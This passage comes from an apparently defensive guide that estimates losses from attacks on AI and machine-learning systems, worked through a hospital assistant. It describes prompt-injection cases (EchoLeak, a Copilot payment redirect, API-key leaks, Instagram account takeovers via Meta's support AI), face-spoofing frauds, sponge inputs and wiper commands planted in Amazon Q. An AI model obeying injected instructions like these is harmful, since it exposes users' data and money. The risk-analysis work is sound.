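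There are stronger reasons to expect simple attacks than the count of incidents. An outsider usually can't see the model and may not know there is one. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers, and the early ones block people who send huge numbers of requests. A spammer has to get past every layer, may wait a long time for a sign of whether he has succeeded, and may not know which part of the system stopped him. This makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

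Attackers can also use knowledge of their subject instead of mathematics. In a 2021 contest, teams had to disguise phishing pages from a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, so ranking attacks by number of queries may not match what such an attacker wants.

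Research papers rarely record the money and time that would matter to an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

None of this is reassuring about prompt injection, which anyone can attempt in ordinary language without computing gradients. A person can type a plausible instruction into a letter, send it, and try different wording if it fails. For a system built on a language model, such simple guesswork may be the main threat.

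### Steering a system towards a chosen state

Working backwards is harder when an attack takes several steps and each may fail. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, offer a way to calculate the attacker's best plan. They treat the physical system, which uses several learned models, as a set of states with certain moves between them. Their example is a simplified self-driving car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. The attacker wants the car to reach one of these states, say "stopped", as soon as possible.

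In each state, the attacker chooses an action that he would like the car to take and tries to fool the models it is using at that moment. He succeeds with probability α, which can differ for every state and action. If he fails, the car does whatever it would have done anyway. The chance that it moves to a given next state is therefore:

α × (1 if the chosen action leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (chance that the car would go there anyway)

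The calculation gives the attacker a reward of 1 when the car is in the target state and 0 otherwise, and it discounts later rewards so that he prefers to get there quickly. A standard method then finds his policy, the best action to attempt in every state. If he controlled the car completely, this would just mean finding the shortest path.

The best action now can depend on a weakness that the attacker will use only later. Suppose that he can make a car in its lane slow down on 90% of attempts, but can then bring it to a halt on only 20%. He can make it start parking on 50% of attempts, and can then halt it on 60%. If he gets one attempt at each step and the car never stops by itself, his chances are:

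- slow down, then stop: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%
- park, then stop: 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

He should begin with the trick that fails more often. A defender who tested only the models that keep the car in its lane would not see why, because the deciding weakness is in the models for parking. (The preprint states that the attacker prefers the route whose last step has the smaller α. This must be a slip, since α is his chance of success.)

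The attacker's method also depends on the car's settings. If the car brakes readily for hazards, the attacker can stop it by making its camera register a small obstacle. If it is set to drive around obstacles, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress and report no test on a real vehicle. They assume that the attacker knows all the states and moves, and his chance of success in each. Their model also leaves out failed attempts in which the car does neither what the attacker wanted nor what it would have done without the attack. For now, the model is more useful for thinking about attacks than for estimating their probabilities.

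The target state is only a step towards the attacker's final goal. An attacker who makes a car stop may want to rob the passenger or to block a motorway. Stopping the car in an empty car park would help with the robbery but not the blockade, so the analyst has to work out the attacker's goal before calculating anything.

### Where the approach can go wrong

Some people attack systems to see what happens. Many of the Twitter users who taught the chatbot Tay to be offensive were probably just amusing themselves, and an analyst looking only for attackers who could profit would have missed them. It is sensible to keep on the list any attack that takes a few minutes and no special access, even if nobody seems to gain from it, because with enough users someone will try it. Lack of motive is a better reason to drop an attack that takes months of skilled work, though an obsessive or deluded attacker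 may still do that work for reasons that make sense only to him.

The analyst may also fail to imagine a use for an attack, such as selling places in the queue. Receptionists, pharmacists and others who deal with the public can help, because they know what patients and fraudsters already try.

Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking its models will eventually become the easiest route. The hospital needs to compare the routes again whenever it strengthens its passwords or gives the assistant new powers.

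Defenders can learn only a limited amount about an attacker's purpose from the attacks themselves. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what he knows, what he can do and what he wants. They prove that, for simple linear models, any single observed attack is consistent with many different attackers. Even if the defender knows two of these, she can't in general work out the third. In experiments on linear models, their method often reproduced an attacker's behaviour almost perfectly while getting his characteristics badly wrong. It did better when given several observed attacks on more complex polynomial models.

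A wrong picture of the attacker could still be useful. Defences based on the inferred attackers gave about 90–100% of the improvement possible with full knowledge. A hospital might therefore block a repeat of an attack without learning its purpose, but it would still struggle to predict the attacker's next move if he changed his method.

### Seven harms become five

Raff and colleagues observe that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer attacks of this kind. Criminals mostly use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. This is a reason for the hospital to prioritise its backups, but the ransomware sources that Raff and colleagues cite date from 2016 and 2018. An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can open patients' records gives attackers an option they had at few hospitals then.

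The analyst can drop model theft from the list of possible goals. Another hospital could rent the same general language model and adapt it to its own patients' messages, and the result would probably suit that hospital better than a stolen copy.

A thief might also want the copy to practice attacks on the original. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several measures of a stolen model. Accuracy is how well the copy does the original task, which would matter to a competitor. Transferability is the share of deceptive inputs made for the copy that also fool the original, which would matter to someone planning a second attack. The grid already counts the second attack in its own row. A company that sells access to its model should still keep theft on its list because, according to the paper, the law protects models only as trade secrets,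 and a leak can end that protection.

The hospital can also take slow loss of accuracy off the list. Even if months of misleading messages got past staff corrections, the attacker would gain little, since small errors spread over thousands of messages don't make a news story. He could discredit the hospital faster by posting false reviews or sending a journalist one embarrassing reply. The hospital should still check the model's accuracy every month, because it can get worse without an attack.

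The other five harms each have a plausible attacker:

| Harm | Likely attacker | What the attacker wants | Why use the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | A criminal gang | Money from blackmail or identity theft | It can look up records, and a patient account is easy to open |
| Prescription fraud | A drug dealer | Drugs to sell | A doctor may approve a convincing draft |
| False advice to patients | The seller of a fake cure | Customers | Patients trust the hospital more than an advertisement |
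| Urgent message ranked low | A patient who wants a quicker reply | A place near the front of the queue | It decides the order |
| Outage | An extortionist | A payment to stop | Flooding it with slow requests requires no break-in |

The impatient patient doesn't want to hurt anyone, but if he finds wording that moves his question about a rash to the top, everyone below him waits longer, and one of them may have chest pain. Someone who wants to hurt a particular patient might cause the delay on purpose, but such attackers are rarer and have other ways to hurt her. Several of the remaining attackers also have other options. The gang could bribe a clerk, and the extortionist could use ransomware. But for them, unlike the attackers in the two dropped rows, the assistant may be the easiest way in.

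The analyst should write beside each dropped row what would bring it back. The row for model theft returns if the hospital starts selling the assistant to other hospitals. The row for slow loss of accuracy returns if staff stop checking the messages that go into training, because the attack would then take much less work.

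## Estimating losses from fraud, hijacked computing and stopped services

Two of the five harms left on the hospital's list, prescription fraud and an outage, result mainly in lost money and working time. They are the easiest to estimate because there is usually a bill, bank statement or timesheet to start from. But published figures for such attacks can be several times too high, often because someone reported the amount at stake as the amount lost.

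### Pricing a fraud

When an attacker fools a model to get money or goods, the analyst can calculate:

loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success − amount recovered

Multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate gives the number of successful attacks. The number per year is the likelihood, which the analyst estimates separately. The other two terms give the loss from one successful attack.

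A benefits fraud in California supplies figures for most of the formula. A man from New Jersey claimed unemployment payments under stolen identities, and had to get past ID.me, a company that checks that claimants are who they say they are. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* gave early figures of at least 78 false claims, of which the state granted about 68, and roughly $900,000 in payments. That is a success rate of 87% and about $13,200 per success:

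78 × 87% × $13,200 ≈ $900,000

These figures were far too low. The U.S. Department of Justice later counted at least 180 claims, and MITRE, in its ATLAS catalogue, puts the payments at at least $3.4 million. An analyst who relied on the first report would have missed nearly three-quarters of the loss.

It is also unclear how much of this loss to attribute to a model. The man put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed the same man. The mistake was accepting the forged licence, so a better face-matching model would not have helped.

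People guess the amount recovered more often than any other term. California's unemployment agency said in a statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice that it had recovered more than $6 billion, but that figure covers fraud of every kind and doesn't show how much was recovered of the $3.4 million that this man withdrew from cash machines. Recovery rates for honest mistakes are no guide to recovery from fraud either. Raff and colleagues point out that a person who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may make him, whereas a fraudster may already have sent it to a country that won't cooperate. They suggest that an error caused by an attacker could cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one.

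### What counts as a success

The success rate and the loss per success have to refer to the same event. They are easy to mismatch because fooling a model and getting the money are often separate steps. MITRE (2026) separates them in its framework for describing fraud. After gaining access, the criminal prepares the fraud ("positioning") and then turns what he has into money ("monetization").

In a court case in Nanjing, most of the account break-ins led to no reported loss. According to a Chinese television report in the AI Incident Database's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025), a man named Fu bought more than 1.95 million people's personal records. He used face-swapping software to enter 23 people's payment accounts and changed the password and linked phone number on five of them. He used one person's bank card to buy two mobile phones for a total of 15,996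 yuan, a little over $2,200.

The average loss is about 695 yuan per account entered, or 15,996 yuan per card used. Multiplying the 23 accounts by the loss per card would make the total 23 times too high. Counting all 1.95 million records as thefts would overstate it far more.

Fu tried several payment platforms and succeeded on only one. A prosecutor blamed that platform for letting people change a password with only a face check. The value of the same fake video therefore depended on what else each platform checked.

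Losses per success also vary widely. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing woman who lost 430,000 yuan within minutes in 2021, when a transfer that should have required her face went through without her. That is about 27 times what Fu spent. A caller posing as a police officer had first persuaded her to move her savings into a new account, so the face check was only one of the things that failed. A few losses this large can dominate an average, and a sample of only ten cases may include none of them or two.

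Large counts of attempts can mislead for the same reason. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos. It mentions significant financial harm but gives no sum. Multiplying the number of videos by the Beijing woman's loss would give 21.5 billion yuan, but that figure is meaningless because nobody knows how many of the videos worked or what the buyers did with them.

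A much smaller theft involved a student in Changsha who used fake face videos to help steal just over 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026), another machine-written summary. In what appears to be the same case, Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that the court took account of his efforts to compensate the victims, so their final loss may have been less than the amount stolen.

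### The $77 million tax fraud

The best-known fraud against a face recognition model took place in Shanghai. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how the criminals bought people's details and sharp photographs on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A specially prepared phone sent the video to the government's identity check in place of a live picture from its camera. Once the video passed the check, the group's shell company issued fake tax invoices to its clients. Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

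Prosecutors put the value of the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Other accounts treated this as the amount the criminals gained. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that the pair had allegedly "netted" 500 million yuan, and MITRE records that they were able to "fraudulently collect $77 million".

The public's loss from a fake invoice is the unpaid tax, not the invoice's face value, which is the price of a sale that never happened. A business pays a forger a fee for the invoice, then claims the false expense to lower its taxable profit. The fee comes out of the tax the business saves, so adding it to the unpaid tax would count part of the loss twice.

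Two other Chinese cases give a rough idea of the proportions:

| What to estimate | Share of face value in another case | Applied to 500 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Forgers' income | 3–6%, the fee that gangs in Shanghai charged | 15–30 million yuan ($2.3–4.6 million) |
| Unpaid tax | About 14%: 226 million yuan of invoices, over 32 million yuan of tax | About 71 million yuan ($10.8 million) |

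The fees come from Shine's *Shanghai police bust 2.7 billion yuan tax fraud* and the tax figures from China Daily's *Media company accused of significant tax evasion*. Neither case closely matches the face recognition case, because the gangs' clients in the first were claiming refunds of value-added tax and the livestreamers in the second were avoiding income tax. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported from the prosecutors' press conference that the invoices in the face recognition case were ordinary value-added tax invoices. Buyers generally can't use these to reclaim the tax, though they can use them to invent expenses. The estimated loss of roughly $10 million is therefore a guess, but a better one than $77 million.

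The fraud worked partly because the model accepted an animated photograph as a living person. The system also accepted a video from a phone whose camera wasn't running, and the criminals could buy all the information they needed about their victims. Better protection at any of these points might have stopped them. On the other hand, Yuan reports that the people who made the videos had used the same method to help others get into payment, security and shopping apps. The 500 million yuan doesn't include those losses, and nobody seems to have added them up.

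A much larger invoice fraud apparently needed no attack on a model. Chen (2023), in *Chinese Police Crack Country’s First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking*, describes a gang that broke into a computer system to inflate a company's recorded stocks of refined oil, then sold false invoices to oil firms. The case involved more than 100 billion yuan, 200 times the face value of the Shanghai invoices. If an analyst counted it among attacks on machine learning, its value would far exceed that of all the other cases here, even though it is no reason to improve a face recognition model.

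The attacker's income doesn't show how much the victim lost either. Biometric Update's *China’s Supreme Court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown* describes a case in which a man made 30,000 yuan ($4,179) by reselling images and videos of faces. His buyers could have used them to steal far more than that, or nothing.

### A bypass with no price of its own

MITRE lists the bypass of Cylance's antivirus product as an exercise, so there is no loss to report. It credits the security firm Skylight Cyber with finding a "universal" string, meaning one that would hide many different malicious files. That is more worrying than a trick that works on one file, but an analyst can't estimate the potential loss without knowing what the files do.

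An analyst at a company that relies on such a detector can estimate the extra infections. Suppose that 20 files carrying the string reach the company's computers in a year. The detector would normally have caught 95% of them, and the company's other safeguards miss 20% of what gets past it:

20 × 95% × 20% = 3.8 extra infections

The bypass costs $760 a year if each infection shows unwanted advertisements and costs $200 to clean up, or $380,000 a year if each one locks up a department's files at a cost of $100,000. These estimates exclude the one file in 20 that the detector would have missed anyway, because the string made no difference to it.

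### Hijacked computers and the billion-dollar estimate

Training and running large models takes expensive computers, which attackers can hijack for their own work. Ray is a free program that spreads AI work across many computers. It accepts jobs from other computers without checking who sent them. Its maintainer, Anyscale, says this is a design decision and that people should run Ray only on a protected network. Some users left it open to the internet, and attackers sent it their own jobs.

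Researchers at Oligo, a security company, found that the attacks had been going on for at least seven months and named the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers stole sensitive information and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024).

The campaign is often associated with a figure of almost $1 billion, but MITRE's publications give different accounts of what it measures. In its ATLAS catalogue, MITRE attributes the estimate to Oligo's researchers and describes it as the value of the compromised machines. Colter and colleagues, writing on a MITRE website, describe it as what users would pay for the hijacked machines and computing time.

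If the first description is right, the figure is not a loss at all, because the owners still have their machines. Suppose that a machine costs $250,000 and its owner could rent a similar one for $25 an hour. Miners use it for three weeks, or 504 hours:

504 × $25 = $12,600

The owner has lost about 5% of the machine's value. The loss is smaller if the machine would otherwise have been idle, and larger if the miners delayed a project with a deadline. Cleaning the machine adds to the loss, as does any theft of data, which needs a separate estimate.

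The second description is closer to a loss, but the figure would still be too high unless the attackers used all the machines throughout the period. To check it, an analyst would need the number of machines, the hours of misuse and the price per hour. Oligo also sells protection against attacks on software, so it benefits when such attacks look expensive. That is a reason not to treat its estimate as a measurement, though it doesn't make the estimate false.

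ShadowRay also required no attack on a model. The intruders used ordinary software that ran whatever they sent, and they could have done the same if the machines had not been used for machine learning. A company that runs Ray should include the risk in its security budget, but the campaign is no evidence that it needs a model that is harder to fool.

### Stolen keys and diverted payments

A thief can also use someone else's paid account with a model provider. A company that builds on a rented language model identifies itself with a secret key, and the provider charges the company for everything done with that key. In 2023 a researcher used prompt injection to obtain the key of MathGPT, a small website that answered mathematics questions. MITRE notes that he could have used up the site's budget. In a later exercise, text researchers planted on the code-sharing site GitHub led an agent built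 on Anthropic's Claude to reveal its owner's key. Both exercises show that keys can leak through a model, but neither provides a loss figure for the formula.

The owner of a key can work out the loss from her own account:

loss = thief's spending per hour × hours until someone cancels the key, up to the account's limit

If a thief with a stolen key spends $400 an hour for the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the bill is $24,000. A monthly limit of $5,000 would cap the bill, but once the thief reached it, the owner's customers would have no service until she raised the limit or replaced the key. Her loss estimate should then include both the $5,000 and the cost of the outage.

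Payments are a more direct target. In August 2024, researchers from the security firm Zenity sent an email to an organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's messages and files. When an employee asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the researchers' details instead and made them appear to come from a trustworthy document. This too was an exercise. Copilot moved no money, and a real thief would still have needed the employee to make the transfer and the bank to let it through.

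The success rate for such a fraud is therefore the share of planted emails that end in a completed payment, which is lower than the share that produce a wrong answer. The loss per success is the size of a typical payment to a supplier, less anything the bank can recall. If an agent can pay by itself, the employee has no chance to notice the fraud before the money is sent, and the most the agent can lose is the limit on each payment multiplied by the number of payments it can make before someone checks. This is a maximum, not an estimate, but an owner can read it from the agent's settings.

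### Inputs that waste time

An energy-latency attack can stop a service with a few requests that are slow to process, without the flood of requests needed to overwhelm an ordinary website. Winder and colleagues call these inputs "sponge examples" and note that they can be the same size as ordinary inputs.

Attackers can make a language model use more computing because the model breaks text into small pieces and does some computing for each one. Unusual text can break into many more pieces than plain English of the same length. The model also writes its answer piece by piece, so a short question that calls for a very long answer takes a lot of computing. An agent can use even more, since one message may start a long series of searches and further prompts.

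Suppose a service can work on 20 requests at a time and usually needs five seconds for each, so it can answer 14,400 an hour. If an attacker finds a request that takes ten minutes, 20 of them occupy the whole service for ten minutes, and 120 occupy it for an hour. The attacker has stopped the service with less than 1% of the requests it can normally handle, so an alarm that only counts requests may never go off.

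The extra computing appears on a bill, but the larger cost is often the work that people have to do while the system is down. It depends on how much time the system normally saves:

cost of manual work = tasks × (minutes by hand − minutes with the system) × pay per minute

Counting all the time a task takes by hand would overstate the loss, because staff spend some time on each task even when the system is working. The loss may also grow faster than the length of the outage. Nurses can cover a two-day outage by working overtime, but a two-month outage would mean hiring temporary staff or leaving messages unanswered.

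### The hospital's estimates

For the hospital, one successful prescription fraud means everything that a fraudster obtains through one false account before someone notices. One successful outage attack means two days without the assistant. The assistant normally handles 1,200 messages a day and saves staff an average of three minutes on each. All the figures are invented:

| Harm | Item | Calculation | Loss | Who bears it |
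|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription fraud | Drugs | 4 prescriptions × $300 | $1,200 | Insurer |
| | Inquiry | 60 hours × $130 | $7,800 | Hospital |
| | Correcting records | 10 hours × $100 | $1,000 | Hospital |
| | **Total** | | **$10,000** | |
| Outage | Manual work | 2,400 messages × 3 minutes = 120 hours, × $60 | $7,200 | Hospital |
| | Extra computing | Provider's bill | $1,800 | Hospital |
| | Finding and blocking the requests | 40 hours × $100 | $4,000 | Hospital |
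| | Patients' time on the phone | 240 patients × half an hour × $25 | $3,000 | Patients |
| | Overflow at nearby clinics | 80 hours × $50 | $4,000 | Clinics |
| | **Total** | | **$20,000** | |

The drugs are a small part of the cost of the fraud. The dealer might sell them for $8,000, but that figure doesn't belong in the table because it is his income, not the insurer's loss. The analyst assumes the hospital recovers nothing, since the dealer will have sold the drugs by the time anyone asks for them back.

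If the hospital pays the extortionist after the first day, the outage total includes the payment but not the second day's costs. Paying once may not end the extortion.

Neither total includes injuries, such as an overdose among the dealer's customers or harm to a patient whose report of chest pain nobody reads during the outage. A price per hour of staff time does not help estimate these injuries.

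The length of the outage is probably the least reliable figure in the table, because the hospital has never had an outage. The hospital can check the three minutes saved per message much more easily, by switching the assistant off for one quiet morning and timing the nurses.

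## Estimating losses of data and of models

"Data loss" can mean four events: a thief reads records through a system that has access to them, a thief recovers training data from the model itself, an attacker deletes or corrupts data, or a rival copies the model. The owner of copied data or a copied model still has the original, so her loss depends on what the thief does with the copy. The loss from a deletion depends on what the owner can restore.

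| Event | What the attacker gets | Who loses | What mainly sets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stolen through the system | Complete, current files | The people in the files and the organisation that held them | How many files the system can open |
| Training data recovered from the model | Fragments, or the fact that someone's record was in the data | The people the data describes, or its authors | How many real people the attacker can identify |
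| Data destroyed or corrupted | Often nothing, sometimes a hold over the victim | Whoever needs the data | The age and safety of the backups |
| Model copied | A model that gives similar answers | The model's owner | Sales lost to the copy |

### A severe flaw with no known victims

*EchoLeak* describes a flaw that the security firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could make Copilot send them company data by emailing an employee once, without the employee clicking on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, notes that Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft had released a fix by June.

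The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, which is the material available to the model while it works. That included the whole chat history, any files or messages Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Aim Labs says Copilot's default settings very likely left most organisations open to the attack.

GCVE (2025), a public database entry for this flaw (CVE-2025-32711), lists two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from NIST. Both organisations judged that an attacker needed no password and no help from the victim, and both rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high. The scores differ only because Microsoft, unlike NIST, also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could alter some data.

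Neither score can be converted into a sum of money, because the scale does not account for the number of records, their contents or the people they describe. A flaw that exposes lunch menus and one that exposes psychiatric notes can both rate "high" for confidentiality.

Nobody seems to have suffered from EchoLeak. Microsoft stated that no attacker had used the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it is also best placed to check. The recorded loss is therefore the cost of finding and fixing the flaw. That is a poor guide to losses from the next flaw, which a thief may find before a researcher does. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw, published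 in October 2025, that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot and also scored 9.3.

### Why permissions set the upper limit

Copilot normally shows an employee only what that employee has permission to see. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that EchoLeak got around this by manipulating how Copilot interpreted the text it read. In effect, this gave the outsider the employee's access, so the same email could do far more damage in a finance director's inbox than in a trainee's, even with the same model and error rate.

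A more accurate model gives in less often, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

A model that resists 99 attempts in 100 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300. If one failure is enough to export everything the assistant can open, better accuracy delays the theft without making it any smaller. (Accuracy matters more when each success yields only one record, or when the owner notices failed attempts and blocks the sender.)

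Willison describes three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that meets all three is at risk however well it scores on accuracy tests. Aim recommends more than adjusting permissions. Gruss, speaking for the firm, told Fortune (2025) that the lasting fix would be a fundamental redesign of how developers build agents. Aim sells protection for such systems, so it benefits if customers share its view of the danger.

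### Two cases with victims

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support system for people who had lost access. They asked Meta's assistant to link someone else's account to an email address they controlled, and the system sent a password reset link there. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people as affected. The campaign began around 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May.

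Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended", according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The company blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the new address with the one on file. If that is right, a better language model would not have prevented the thefts. They were possible because the support system could hand over an account without a reliable check on the request.

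The reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, protected accounts from the attack. Meta said the attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* had reported earlier that the attack bypassed it. An analyst estimating how many accounts a similar attack would capture needs to know which is true.

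The losses vary widely between accounts. The Decoder notes that some short usernames can sell for six-figure sums, but hardly anyone would pay for an ordinary one. Multiplying even $100,000 by all 20,225 accounts would therefore give a total, $2 billion, that is far too high. A typical victim lost some time and perhaps some privacy. If each victim spent an hour recovering the account, and an hour is worth $20, the lost time comes to about $400,000. Meta said it had no evidence of what information, if any, the attackers had viewed. They could have reached private messages, so a victim might have lost no privacy or might have suffered harm as serious as a ruined marriage.

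The other case involved no deception of a model. Drift, a chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers, holds tokens, which are digital keys to the companies' records at the software firm Salesforce. Thieves obtained these tokens and exported large volumes of data between about 8 and 18 August 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the group knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so some of them may have lost nothing of value.

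An estimate of the hospital's losses should include this route even though it bypasses the assistant's model, because anyone who holds the assistant's keys can read whatever the assistant can read.

### The cost per record

Surveys of data breaches often give an average cost per record, but multiplying it by the number of records at risk is an unreliable way to estimate a loss, as the hospital's estimate shows.

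Suppose that the assistant should open only the sender's record but has the technical power to open all 200,000. One successful theft means everything that a gang takes before someone notices, which the analyst puts at 200 records a day for ten days. All the figures are invented:

| Item | Calculation | Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 500 hours × $160 | $80,000 | Hospital |
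| Lawyers and a fine | Estimate | $120,000 | Hospital |
| Letters and a helpline | 2,000 patients × $10 | $20,000 | Hospital |
| Identity theft | 40 patients × $1,500 | $60,000 | Patients |
| Patients' time | 2,000 patients × half an hour × $20 | $20,000 | Patients |
| **Total** | | **$300,000** | |

The investigation, lawyers and fine cost $200,000 in this example, however many records the gang takes. Everything else comes to $50 per patient:

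loss = $200,000 + ($50 × records)

The average for this theft is $150 per record. The table below compares the formula with an analyst's answer if she had only that average:

| Records stolen | Loss from the formula | Loss at $150 per record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $201,000 | $3,000 |
| 2,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 200,000 | $10.2 million | $30 million |

The average understates the loss from the small theft by a factor of 67 and overstates the loss from the large one by a factor of about three. A survey's average has the same fault because it depends on the sizes of the breaches sampled. It may also omit the victims' own losses if the respondents work for the organisations that lost the data.

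The straight-line formula is an approximation. A regulator may fine more per record for a larger breach, while a printer may charge less per letter. Some records also cost far more than $50. A blackmailer could demand thousands from one patient with a secret, and the table has no price for her fear that he will publish it. The analyst should list such cases alongside the total, as she does with injuries, rather than average them across all the records.

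By the same formula, the loss would be $10.2 million if the gang could copy the whole database before anyone noticed. If the assistant could open only the sender's own record, a false account would expose no patients and a stolen password would expose one. The analyst uses $300,000 as the estimate for the hospital as it is and records $10.2 million as the upper limit.

### Data recovered from the model

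The hospital trained its assistant on patients' past messages, so the model may reveal some of them. Extracting them is usually less worthwhile for an attacker than getting the assistant to open a record. The attacker can't choose which messages the model has memorized, the messages may be years old, and a language model also generates convincing messages from patients who don't exist.

The number of fragments he collects will therefore overstate the loss. Suppose he gets 400 passages that look like patients' messages. Only 100 copy real messages, and 30 of those identify a patient. The hospital's formula gives $200,000 + (30 × $50), or $201,500, nearly all of which is the fixed cost of finding out what happened. The hospital may also have to retrain the model without the exposed messages, because deleting them from its files won't remove them from the model.

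Membership inference reveals only whether a person's record was in the training data. A model often makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on. The attacker therefore measures the model's error on the details he already has about the person, and guesses "yes" if the error is below a threshold. A lower threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more of the people who were in the data.

The share of his "yes" guesses that are right is:

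(members × hit rate) / (members × hit rate + others × false-alarm rate)

Suppose an attacker tries to work out which of a city's 100,000 residents were among the 1,000 patients in a study of a rare disease. An attack with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 600 patients and 9,900 other people, so only about 6% of the people it flags were in the study. With a stricter threshold, the hit rate falls to 5% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The attack then flags 50 patients and about ten other people, so about 83% of the people it flags were in the study.

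Average accuracy would rank these attacks in the wrong order for an attacker searching the whole city. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the looser version would score 75% and the stricter one 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But the stricter attack exposes 50 people with fair confidence. An analyst should ask for the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate and the number of people the attacker would have to search.

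The odds are different for an attacker with one person in mind. Suppose an employer already thinks there is a 50% chance that a job applicant took part in the study. A "yes" from the looser attack would raise that to 86%, which might be enough for the employer to reject the applicant. The harm also depends on what membership reveals. Having once sent a message to an addiction clinic is more likely to be sensitive than having sent one to a large general hospital.

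Raff and colleagues rate attacks that recover training data as unlikely but costly when the attacker doesn't have full access to the model. They consider the problem "solvable", mainly through differential privacy, a method that adds randomness to limit what anyone can learn about one person's record. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. One of their cases shows an easier way to get training data. A badly configured web service left a facial recognition company's training data and code open to anyone, so a thief could take whole files instead of extracting fragments from a model.

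### Data destroyed or corrupted

In July 2025, a hacker added commands to Amazon Q, an assistant for programmers, instructing it to wipe users' computers. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the hacker's first submission to 13 July and the release containing the commands to 17 July. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the tampering to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The hacker used the token to add code to the project, and an automatic process then included it in the public release.

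The commands never ran because the code around them contained a syntax error. AWS found no changes to customers' systems, and McLaughlin of *The Information* reports that the company said no customers lost data. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose the assistant's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). The error, whether deliberate or accidental, protected customers when Amazon's checks had not.

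INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) scores the flaw 4.0 on the same version of the scale that gave EchoLeak 9.3. That is reasonable for code that could not run, but an analyst using the case to prepare for the next attack should estimate the losses from code that could. SC Media reports that the assistant had been installed more than 964,000 times, but that total counts every installation since launch, so it doesn't show how many computers received the bad release.

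A company can estimate its own loss from its backups:

loss = people affected × (hours to restore + hours of lost work) × pay per hour

Suppose that an agent wipes the computers of 40 programmers who earn $80 an hour. Each needs three hours to reinstall everything. The company backs up their work every night, so a wipe in the middle of an eight-hour day destroys four hours of it:

40 × (3 + 4) × $80 = $22,400

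If the agent can also delete the backups, and each programmer has to redo 500 hours of work, the loss rises to about $1.6 million. Again, the loss depends more on the agent's permissions than on how easily someone can fool it.

Corrupted data can cause greater losses than deleted data because people go on using it. A missing price list stops work until someone restores it, but a price list with a few altered figures may produce wrong invoices for months, and by then the backups may contain the same errors. The estimate should include the losses from every decision made with the false data before someone notices, and the time needed to find the last clean copy.

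The hospital's assistant can read patients' records but cannot change or delete them, so its list of harms has no row for destroyed records. The list will need one if the hospital lets the assistant update a patient's allergies.

### A copied model

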